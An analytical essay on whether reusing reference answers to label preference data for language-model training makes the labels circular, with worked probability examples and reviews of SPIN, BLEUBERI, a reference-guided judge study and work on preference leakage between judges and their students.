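The damage to this kind of evidence is a matter of degree, and Bayes' rule gives its size. Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are competent, meaning that the model worked them out correctly, and suppose that all of these match the reference. Let $m$ be the chance that any other answer matches anyway. The probability that a matching answer is competent is then

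$$P(\text{competent}\mid\text{match})=\frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,m}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of answers are competent and all of these match the reference, while the other answers match by chance 5% of the time. The probability that a matching answer is competent is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05), or 0.93, so a match is strong evidence of competence. Now suppose the model has trained on the references, and half of the other answers match by recall while the rest still match by chance 5% of the time. The match rate among the other answers, $m$, is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the probability falls to 0.56.

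Before the exposure, a competent answer was 20 times as likely to match as any other, but afterwards it is only about 1.9 times as likely. The label would be fully circular if recall covered all the remaining cases. Every answer would then match, and the probability that a matching answer is competent would be 0.40, which the developer could have assumed without looking at any labels.

The overall match rate rises from 43% to 71.5%, although the share of competent answers has not changed. A model with no recall that was competent on 70% of the questions would have the same match rate, because 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.715. A developer therefore can't tell from the match rate alone whether a model has learned to solve many more problems or has memorised their answers. In practice, instruction tuning may do some of both.

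Exposure spoils only the favourable evidence. In this example, an answer that doesn't match is never competent, whether or not the model has trained on the reference. If a model gives $295 after training on a text that says $280, the developer has every reason to worry. (On tasks with many good answers, of course, a mismatch may just be a different good answer.)

### When nearly every answer matches

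A preference pair is most useful when one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the model matches the reference with probability $p$ and its five answers to a prompt are independent, the chance that they include both a matching and a non-matching one is

$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5$$

Suppose, again for illustration, that training on the references raises the match rate from 0.5 to 0.95. The chance that a prompt has a contrast falls from 94% to 23%. With 60,000 prompts, the number with a contrast falls from about 56,000 to under 14,000. The number could fall further if match rates differ between prompts. If the model always matched on 95% of the prompts and never on the rest, the average rate would still be 0.95, but no prompt would have a contrast.

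A pipeline that takes the best and worst of five answers can still produce a pair when all five reach the same result. If every answer to Benjamin's question gives $280, the label has to depend on something other than the result. It might reward a clearer explanation, which is useful, or wording closer to the reference, which trains the model to imitate the reference further. It might also be close to random.

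A shortage of contrast doesn't prove that the labels are circular, because a model that has learned to add up bills will also give few wrong totals. In that case there is little left to teach it on this prompt. But a model that only recalls the total might still fail on a bill with different prices. Benjamin's question no longer shows that failure, so no pair of answers to it can correct the model.

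### When the model copies the reference's mistakes

When a reference is wrong, training on it can make the label less reliable as evidence that the preferred answer is correct. In an illustrative set of 1,000 preference pairs, each with its own reference, 100 references are wrong. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge always follows the reference. Before the model trains on the references, its incorrect answer repeats the reference's mistake in 10 of the 100 affected pairs. The judge prefers the incorrect answer in those 10, so 1% of all labels are reversed.

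Training on the references makes the model more likely to repeat their mistakes. If the number of pairs that compare a copied mistake with a correct answer rises from 10 to 60, reversed labels rise from 1% to 6%. A developer who checks the labels against the references sees no change, because both before and after training, the judge chooses the matching answer whenever only one answer matches.

The share of bad labels rises from 5.5% to 8% if we include wrong guesses on pairs where neither answer matches the reference. But guesses push the model in no consistent direction, while the reversed labels all push it towards mistakes it already learned during instruction tuning.

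With still more copying, the labels can seem to improve. Suppose each of two answers independently repeats a wrong reference's mistake with probability $r$ and is otherwise correct. The label can be reversed only if exactly one answer repeats the mistake. The chance of that is $2r(1-r)$, which is highest at 50% when $r$ is 0.5 and falls to 9.5% when $r$ is 0.95. Reversed labels become rarer because there are hardly any correct answers left to reject.

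### Incorporation bias and criterion contamination

Medicine and personnel testing have long had names for related faults. A medical study assesses a test by comparing its results with a reference standard, which is supposed to show who has the condition. If the test's own result helps determine that standard, the study has incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study on whether a hand x-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The standard is whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the x-ray when deciding whether to operate. The same article finds this bias in three studies of police evaluations for drug influence, in which one sobriety test was both under study and part of the standard for impairment.

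According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, incorporation bias makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Employers have a similar problem when they check whether a selection test works. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how they compare test scores with a later measure, called the criterion, such as training grades or supervisors' ratings. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee had a top score in a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decision making. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions. The text calls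 this criterion contamination, where something irrelevant has entered the criterion, and distinguishes it from criterion deficiency, where something relevant is missing. A reference that is too narrow for a request for advice is deficient, even if no model has trained on it.

Both faults are much like reusing the labelling references in the final evaluation. The references decide the labels and then help decide whether the labels worked, much as the x-ray influences the surgery that is meant to test it. When the trained model has been exposed to the reference, the reference has shaped the model's answer, rather than the answer shaping the reference.

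Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) describe a closer parallel in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of the studies, the standard was an expert's reading of the same image the system used, and in another the standard was unclear. Many of these lesions don't show on an x-ray, so the system and the expert will tend to miss the same ones. The reviewers call this correlated errors on a shared source. They distinguish it from incorporation bias because the expert didn't use the system's output.

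Testing a system against expert labels can greatly overstate how many lesions it detects. Experts reading a single digital x-ray found only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. Suppose a system flags 90% of the lesions that experts mark and 2% of the cases they leave unmarked. If the same rates hold for real lesions, the system detects 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%, of them. Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario, not a correction, because a system could also find lesions that the experts missed.

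They also compare two tests of one commercial product family, which had a sensitivity of 92.3% when judged against readers of the same x-rays and 47.9% when judged against specialists who had independently read 3D scans. The tests also differed in size, patients and conditions, so the choice of standard may explain only part of the gap.

Hiding the system's output from the expert prevents incorporation bias, but not errors that come from the expert and the system relying on the same x-ray. Similarly, hiding a model's identity from the judge wouldn't help when the judge uses a reference the model was trained on, because that reference has already influenced the model's answer.

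Alkhattab and Bokhary add that a standard can be adequate for one claim but not for another. An expert's reading of an x-ray is a suitable standard if the claim is only that a system finds what experts see. In the same way, a reused reference is a good test of whether a model has learned to reproduce its references, but not of whether it can solve the problems.

### Labels that reward only closeness

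In the cases so far, the judge answered a question about each pair, such as which total is right. If it instead only picks the answer closer to the reference, the reference would beat every other answer, so preference training has the same target as instruction tuning.

The mathematics of preference training makes this precise. Let $d(y,r)$ be the distance of an answer $y$ from the reference $r$, and suppose that training treats a smaller distance as a higher reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

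$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-d(y,r)/\beta}$$

The last factor is 1 for the reference and smaller for any answer at a distance from it, so every other answer loses probability relative to the reference, even if it is better. This result doesn't fully apply to prompts such as RefEval, because a judge that also checks facts or whether the answer follows the instruction can still prefer an answer for reasons that aren't in the reference.

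*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) openly uses this kind of label, without a judge. Its method, SPIN, starts with an instruction-tuned model. The model writes a new answer to each tuning prompt, and SPIN labels the original tuning answer as better and the new one as worse, whatever they contain. It then trains the model on these pairs and repeats the process with the trained model. With the loss used in the paper, each round works like DPO with the tuning answer always as $y_w$.

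They prove that if the model already produces answers with the same probabilities as the tuning data, it is at an optimum of the SPIN loss, so further training can't lower the loss. If the probabilities differ, the model is not at an optimum for a suitable setting of $\lambda$, which plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. The result assumes that the model can match the data exactly, and it describes ideal optimisation rather than what a real training run will reach.

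For ideal optimisation, they also give a formula for each round. If $p_t$ is the model before round $t$ and $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the tuning answers, then

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose that, for Benjamin's request for advice on cutting his bill, 80% of the answers in the tuning data suggest sharing one copy of the novel and 20% suggest borrowing the philosophy books from a library, while 60% of the model's answers suggest the library. With $\lambda=2$, one round lowers the model's share of library answers to 38% and a second lowers it to 28%. Further rounds move it towards 20%, even if the library is the better suggestion.

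In one example from the paper, the tuned model was asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. It answered that 55% used cars and gave exact figures for three alternatives. The tuning answer included a caveat about the lack of current data and named buses as historically the most popular. After one round of SPIN, the model dropped the suspicious figures and gave a similarly cautious answer, naming public transport. The caution is an improvement, but matching the tuning answer more closely doesn't establish whether cars or public transport is right.

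Chen, Deng and colleagues accept that a fixed set of target answers "imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model. They describe these answers as human, but the dialogues in their experiment came from OpenAI's Turbo models, so synthetic references set the ceiling.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, draw an even closer connection between SPIN and imitation. They show that a simplified version of SPIN, with a linear loss, updates the model exactly as instruction tuning does on average. The update has one part that makes the tuning answer more probable and another that makes the model's own answer less probable. If the answers come from the current model, the second part averages to zero:

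$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so pushing each answer down in proportion to how often the model writes it has no overall effect, and only the part that imitates the tuning answer is left. SPIN itself uses a different loss and takes its answers from the previous round's model, so the cancellation is only approximate, but the target is the same.

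### The case for reusing references

SPIN raised the average score of a 7B model on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, even though the model had already trained on the same data. Further instruction tuning on that data added less than one point, which suggests that SPIN does more than continue imitation. The benchmarks included tests of school mathematics and common misconceptions, and their scores didn't measure closeness to the tuning answers, so the third kind of exposure can't explain the gain. After one or two rounds, SPIN also performed about as well as DPO with 62,000 additional preference pairs labelled by GPT-4.

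These results support a serious argument for reusing references. Instruction tuning trains the model only on the reference text, not on its own mistakes, such as a total of $295. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and a label can make its actual mistakes less probable. Reuse also gets the developer more from references it has already paid for. On this view, the labels don't need to be good evidence of ability, because an independent final evaluation can show whether training worked.

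Swamy and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence for this defence, although they reused human preferences rather than reference answers. They trained models to summarise posts, first by instruction tuning and then by DPO on human preference pairs, and trained a separate reward model on the same pairs. The DPO-trained model then wrote 25 new summaries per prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and a further round of DPO used these two as a pair. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries to be better, although the extra round used no new human data. A second pass over the original pairs, included to control for the extra training, did less well.

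This gain looks paradoxical because neither the reward model nor the new summaries can add information about human preferences beyond what the training pairs contain. Swamy and colleagues doubt that practice on the model's own mistakes fully explains the gain, since results barely improved when they nearly tripled the number of prompts for new summaries. They suggest that it is easier to learn to recognise a good answer than to write one. For instance, it is easier to check that a plan brings Benjamin's bill under $200 than to think of the plan. A reward model can therefore learn more from the same pairs than the writing model did, and pass it on through its labels. In line with this, a much smaller reward model picked summaries almost as well as one the size of the writing model.

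If the same is true of references, a judge that has trained on them can still give useful labels to a model that has also trained on them. But a preference pair records both what people liked and what they rejected, while a reference records only one good answer, so a model may have less left to learn from a reference after training on it. SPIN is more direct evidence that models can keep learning from references they have trained on, but its gains shrank quickly. The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about one point in the last two together.

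The defence is also weaker when references are wrong. If a method helps the model learn more from the references, the model also learns more from their mistakes, and an independent evaluation may not cover the questions where those mistakes occur. Even when every reference is right, the defence justifies reusing them only for teaching, so it gives a developer no reason to read a 71.5% match rate as the share of problems the model can solve.

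## What happens when references are reused after instruction tuning?

One way to test the case for reuse is to tune a model on a set of references, label its new answers using the same references, train it on those labels, and evaluate it on other prompts. Shi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) did this with a judge model labelling the answers. The *BLEUBERI* team did it for one of their three models, using BLEU instead of a judge.

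The usual order of training makes it easy to reuse references. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented way of training models after pre-training, describes the standard recipe as instruction tuning followed by preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, has the same order and adds reinforcement learning at the end. Developers who follow this order don't necessarily reuse references, because preference training may use new prompts or a judge with no references. *Tulu 3* points out that most successful models come with little information about their training data, so outsiders often can't check whether references were reused.

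Developers can also reuse references unintentionally. Shi and colleagues tuned one of their starting models on the public Tulu 3 tuning set, which has 939,000 examples, and *BLEUBERI* took references from the same set. Applying the *BLEUBERI* method to that model would reward it for matching answers it had already trained on.

### How Shi and colleagues labelled the answers

Shi and colleagues started from two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Meta had already trained the Llama model to follow instructions. The Qwen model had only been pre-trained, so Shi and colleagues tuned it on the Tulu 3 dataset.

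Both models were trained on DeepSeek-V3's references and then given one pass of DPO. For DPO, each tuned model answered 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a varied dataset, and used the RefEval prompt to label its own answers against those same references. Each prompt had five answers, and each answer's score was averaged over its comparisons with the other four. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair.

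The paper reports two passes over the data in the tuning stage, but it also says this stage used 883,000 examples, far more than the 60,000 references. The larger number probably refers to the earlier tuning of Qwen on the Tulu 3 set. Training on the references probably also took two passes, which is likely too few for a model of this size to memorise many long answers word for word.

Comparing every pair makes the labels less sensitive to the judge's random mistakes. If the judge is right in 77.5% of comparisons, which was Llama-3-8B's accuracy with RefEval before this tuning, and its mistakes are independent, the worst of the five answers would win all four of its comparisons only about 0.3% of the time (0.225⁴). But a mistake in the reference affects all ten comparisons, so averaging doesn't remove it. The judge's bias towards one position may also remain, because 600,000 comparisons for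 60,000 prompts are only enough to compare each pair in one order.

### What the labels added

The benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measure how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also ran DPO with labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers without a reference, and from ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure only how close an answer is to the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context.

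| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no tuning on the references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Tuning on the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Tuning, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Tuning, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
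| Tuning, then DPO with the reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Tuning, then DPO with the reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Tuning, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Reference-guided labels raised the scores by 16.5 to 21.2 points over tuning alone, so the models could still improve a lot after training on the references. Labels from a judge that didn't see the references produced most of that gain, 70% to 71% for Llama, and 77% and 87% for Qwen.

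Showing the judge the references raised Llama's scores by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, and Qwen's by 4.9 and 2.3. The AlpacaEval differences are far larger than the paper's confidence intervals of about ±0.7. On Arena-Hard, the intervals overlap slightly for Llama and substantially for Qwen. The paper gives only one score per method, so it's hard to know how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

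The gains are still useful in practice. The reference-guided judge did about as well as ArmoRM for Llama and somewhat better for Qwen, without the preference data that a reward model needs.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that tuning on good references beats going straight to DPO with ArmoRM. That was true in three of the four comparisons, but ArmoRM did slightly better for Qwen on Arena-Hard.

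The same starting Llama model scored 51.6 on AlpacaEval and 36.2 on Arena-Hard after training with SimPO, another preference-training method, on ArmoRM labels. Both scores are more than 20 points below the reference-guided results. This comparison is less informative about the labels because the SimPO model never trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers, so the gap includes the benefit of tuning on them.

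Neither small model scored as high as DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references and scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. So if the references limit how well the models can perform, both models were still well below that limit on average.

### How far does closeness alone go?

The ROUGE and BERTScore labels are the closest to purely circular, because they reward only similarity to a text the model has already trained on. The idea of using BERTScore this way comes from RefAlign, a 2025 method by Zhao, Zhu and Yang. The next table shows each label's gain over tuning alone as a share of the reference-guided judge's gain.

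| Labels | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 13% | 60% | 10% | 62% |
| BERTScore | 26% | 65% | 31% | 45% |
| Reference-free judge | 71% | 70% | 77% | 87% |

Choosing preference pairs by ROUGE similarity to the reference did worse than using either judge on both benchmarks, but the gap depended heavily on the benchmark. ROUGE added little on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it added about ten points to each model's score and brought Llama within two points of its score with the reference-free judge. Even a crude measure of similarity to a reference the model has already been trained on can therefore produce useful preference pairs.

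The difference in prompts may explain this. Arena-Hard has more coding and mathematics, where an answer close to the reference is more likely to be right, while AlpacaEval has more open-ended prompts. Answer length may also explain it. The AlpacaEval scores correct for length, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the Arena-Hard scores do. If they don't, training on closeness labels could have raised scores there by making the models' answers as long as DeepSeek-V3's.

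Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark prompts into four types and compared the reference-guided and reference-free judges on each. References helped both models substantially in coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more extensive training, which Meta had given Llama, before it can use a reference well on open-ended tasks. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

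The overall scores don't fit neatly with the breakdown. If references help most with coding and mathematics, we would expect them to add more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, but they added less for both models. This makes explanations based on task type alone less convincing, though it doesn't contradict the breakdown, because the two scales aren't directly comparable.

### Do the benchmarks answer the charge of circularity?

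The benchmarks have new prompts, and their judges don't see the references, so the gains can't come from recall alone. But part of the improvement may be stylistic. Models from the GPT-4 family judge both benchmarks, and they rate DeepSeek-V3's own answers very highly. A small model that learns to write like DeepSeek-V3 could score better on new prompts without solving more problems. The ROUGE results suggest that copying DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary isn't enough to raise scores, at least on AlpacaEval. Tone, layout and level of detail are harder to rule out, because ROUGE barely measures them. A run with labels from RefMatch, where the judge assesses similarity in meaning and style, would have helped, but Shi and colleagues didn't include one.

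A benchmark also evaluates the trained model, not the labels. Training can raise the average score even if many labels are wrong, as long as the correct ones have more influence. A developer therefore can't use a 19.2-point rise to judge how reliable the label on a particular pair is.

### A puzzling result with weaker references

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

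| Training | DeepSeek-V3, AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3, Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, showing them to the judge added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method helps whichever model writes the references. But the AlpacaEval gain is small, and the Arena-Hard gain is strange because the final model scored almost as well there as the model that used DeepSeek-V3's references, despite being nearly 29 points behind it on AlpacaEval.

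A judge's bias towards its own model family can't easily explain the whole gain on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o judges that benchmark and may favour answers that resemble those of GPT-4o-mini, which is from the same family. But tuning on GPT-4o-mini's references should also produce such answers, and tuning alone gave a slightly lower Arena-Hard score with those references than with DeepSeek-V3's. The gain was also small on AlpacaEval, where the judge is GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Family bias could be the main cause only if the reference-guided labels taught the model something that tuning hadn't, and if GPT-4o favoured it much more than GPT-4 did.

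The reference-free result is also odd, because those labels raised the Arena-Hard score by only 1.0 point, compared with 11.6 in the DeepSeek-V3 experiment. If that run went badly, the 16.6-point gain exaggerates the value of the references. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, and only repeated runs could show how much of the gain is noise.

### What the comparisons leave out

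"Reference-free" describes only the judge's prompt here. The judge in those runs had also trained on the references, so its weights probably held some of their content. Comparing the two judges therefore measures the benefit of showing the reference again to a judge that has already learned from it. It doesn't measure the effect of the earlier training, which was the same for both.

To measure that effect, Shi and colleagues would have needed a run with references that the model had not trained on. If that run had produced a better model, reusing references would have done harm, whereas no difference would have meant that reuse did little harm in this setting. The 5.6-point gain on AlpacaEval is compatible with either result.

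There is also no run in which a judge labelled the answers using references it had not trained on. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct could have been that judge. The closest substitute is ArmoRM, which predates DeepSeek-V3 and so can't have trained on its answers. The tuned judges did about as well as ArmoRM or better, so training on the references did no obvious damage. But ArmoRM is also a specialised reward model and never sees the references, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

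Finally, nobody checked the labels on the training pairs. RefEval's accuracy figures come from ordinary chat models judging other models' answers with references from GPT-4o, whereas in the training experiment newly tuned models judged their own answers with references from DeepSeek-V3. Human labels on a sample of the training pairs would show whether these judges were as accurate. Pairs with a wrong reference would be the most useful to check, because the model may have copied the mistake into its own answer and then favoured that answer.

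### Rewarding overlap with old and new references

*BLEUBERI* offers a rough comparison between models that had trained on the references and models that hadn't. The team sampled 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and their answers from the Tulu 3 set. People wrote 45% of the answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

They used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each answer $k$ gets a reward $R_k$, which is its BLEU score against the reference. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

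$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\operatorname{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_k$ more probable and those with a negative $A_k$ less probable. One prompt in the paper asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better of two replies scored 0.18 on BLEU and the other 0.10, partly because the better one had headings for both languages and the correct figure of 6.1 billion.

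Llama-3.1-8B couldn't yet handle chat prompts well, so the team first tuned it on all 50,000 answers. BLEU therefore rewarded Llama for matching answers it had already trained on. The team didn't tune their two Qwen models this way. The contrast is imperfect, though, because Qwen's pre-training probably included instruction data, some of which could have come from the same public sources.

The table shows each model's average score on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Llama's starting score was measured after the initial tuning.

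| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Instruction tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Instruction tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU raised the larger Qwen model's average by 10.3 points, the smaller one's by 3.7 and Llama's by 3.1. The reward model, which doesn't use references, raised them by 11.6, 6.1 and 2.5 points respectively. Llama was apparently harder to improve by either method, so its small gain from BLEU doesn't necessarily mean that it had little left to learn from the references. It was also the only model for which BLEU beat the reward model, though by just 0.6 points.

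The choice of prompts may have reduced the effect of Llama's exposure to the references. For each model, the team kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For Llama, they apparently did this after the initial tuning, which would have left out the references it had learned best. Shi and colleagues did not select prompts this way.

A separate test on the larger Qwen model shows how much prompt selection matters. Training with BLEU rewards on 1,000 prompts led to an average score of 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which is slightly below the starting score. Easy prompts are those where the model's answers already resemble the reference, and instruction tuning on the references should create more of them. These results fit the idea that reuse leaves fewer useful contrasts, although easy prompts may also differ in other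 ways, such as asking for shorter answers.

*BLEUBERI* also tried tuning the Qwen models before GRPO and found that they ended up worse than with GRPO alone. This is the paper's closest comparison of different levels of exposure within one model, but it reports no figures for it. Tuning can also change a model's style or make its answers less varied, so the result doesn't show that exposure to the references was the cause. A run with initial tuning on different answers would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of exposure.

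### Is the reward doing more than further tuning?

Tuning Llama again on the 5,000 hardest references worked at least as well as using BLEU to reward overlap with them. It raised the average score from 29.1 to 33.2, compared with 32.2 for BLEU. With longer tuning, the score fell to 32.1. Llama's gain from BLEU may therefore come mostly from more training on difficult examples. Shi and colleagues didn't report a run with extra tuning on the references, so we don't know how much of the second stage's gain it could have matched. Further tuning added little in the SPIN experiment, so the answer probably varies with the data and the model.

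Random rewards, however, raised the larger Qwen model's score by only one point and lowered the smaller one's by 4.3. Training a model on its own answers evidently isn't enough if the rewards carry no information. Arbitrary labels are therefore less likely to explain the large gains Shi and colleagues found, though their experiment used DPO and different starting models.

The models trained with BLEU also did more than copy their references. The larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The team suspects that GRPO amplified a habit from Qwen's pre-training, which would mean that rewarding similarity to references can strengthen habits the references don't show.

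Two annotators also compared answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. Across 120 prompts, one annotator preferred the BLEU-trained version's answer or called a tie in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both annotators were members of the research team, and the kappa for their agreement was only 0.34 on the 63 pairs where neither chose a tie. They didn't evaluate Llama, the model with reused references, so its results have no human check.

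### Why closeness did better in one experiment

Closeness to the reference worked nearly as well as a reward model in *BLEUBERI*, but much worse than one in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Prior training on the references doesn't seem to explain the difference. Shi and colleagues' models had trained on every reference and the Qwen models in *BLEUBERI* had not, but the Llama model in *BLEUBERI* had also trained on its references, and BLEU still worked as well for it as the reward model.

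Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks. Closeness did worst on AlpacaEval, which *BLEUBERI* didn't use. On Arena-Hard, ROUGE trailed ArmoRM by only 6.5 points for Shi and colleagues' Llama and 4.8 for their Qwen. Shi and colleagues also labelled all 60,000 prompts by closeness, including those where the tuned model already wrote something close to the reference. Keeping only the hardest prompts, as *BLEUBERI* did, might have narrowed the gap further.

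## Does a shared origin of references and judge bias the labels?

A judge can unfairly favour a trained model's answers even if the model hasn't memorised any of the references. Suppose the model that wrote the references always sets out sums as a list with the total in bold. A model tuned on them will probably set out Benjamin's bill the same way, and also a hotel bill that isn't in any of the references. A judge related to the references' writer may prefer this layout whether or not the total is right. Using new prompts doesn't prevent this, because the trained model can apply the style to any prompt.

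Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a judge's bias towards models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. They call this preference leakage, and they distinguish three ways in which the judge and the writer of the training answers can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, by further tuning or by training on its outputs.
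- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

The judges in Shi and colleagues' pipeline had the second kind of link to DeepSeek-V3, because they had trained on its references.

### Measuring the bias

Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then tuned one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used versions of these two models that had only been pre-trained, since the chat versions might already have learned from other models' answers. A model tuned on a judge's answers is called that judge's student.

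Students of two different judges then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and both judges compared the answers without references. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of judge $i$'s student according to judge $j$, and let $\bar W_i=(W_{ii}+W_{ij})/2$ be that student's average over the two judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

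As an invented example, suppose judge A picks its own student in 60% of comparisons with judge B's student, while judge B picks A's student in only 36%. With no ties, B's student wins 40% under judge A and 64% under judge B. A's student averages 48%, and its own judge's figure is 12 points higher, which is 25% of 48. B's student averages 52%, and its own judge's figure is also 12 points higher, which is 23% of 52. The score is the mean of the two percentages, 24%. If the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 60 − 36 = 24 points.

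Both judges compare the same answers, so a difference in quality can't produce a positive score by itself. If A's student were better and both judges detected this, it would win 60% of comparisons with each judge and the score would be zero.

The table shows the scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Judges | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
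| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |

These scores changed little when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment three times. But with Mistral students, rewording the judging prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### Why do GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage?

All the large scores in the table involve Gemini. Suppose each judge gives its own student a fixed bonus, and a pair's score is the sum of the two bonuses. The Mistral scores then imply a bonus of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Three human annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their majority verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least, which supports this order. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama may therefore score near zero because neither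 judge is strongly biased.

But fixed bonuses don't fit the results for a fourth judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Mistral students, Claude's score was 10.4% when paired with GPT-4o, 11.8% with Gemini and −3.5% with Llama. Claude would need a bonus of about 7 points to explain the GPT-4o figure and about −8 to explain the Gemini figure. How much a judge favours its student must therefore also depend on the rival.

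GPT-4o and Llama may rate the same kinds of answers highly. If both overrated the style of GPT-4o's student, both would give the student too many wins, and the score would still be near zero. The score detects only biases on which the judges differ, so a low score doesn't show that either judge is fair.

The two judges' students did at least write differently. A small classifier trained to tell which of the three judges' students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. It could have reached only about 67% if two of the three had been indistinguishable.

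### What makes leakage stronger or weaker

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, for which the basic score was 23.6%.

| Variation | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the tuning answers | 23.6 |
| The judge's student wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3 |
| The judge's student wrote them, for different prompts | 22.3 |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9 |
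| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8 |
| The judge only labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2 |
| The judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −2.7 |

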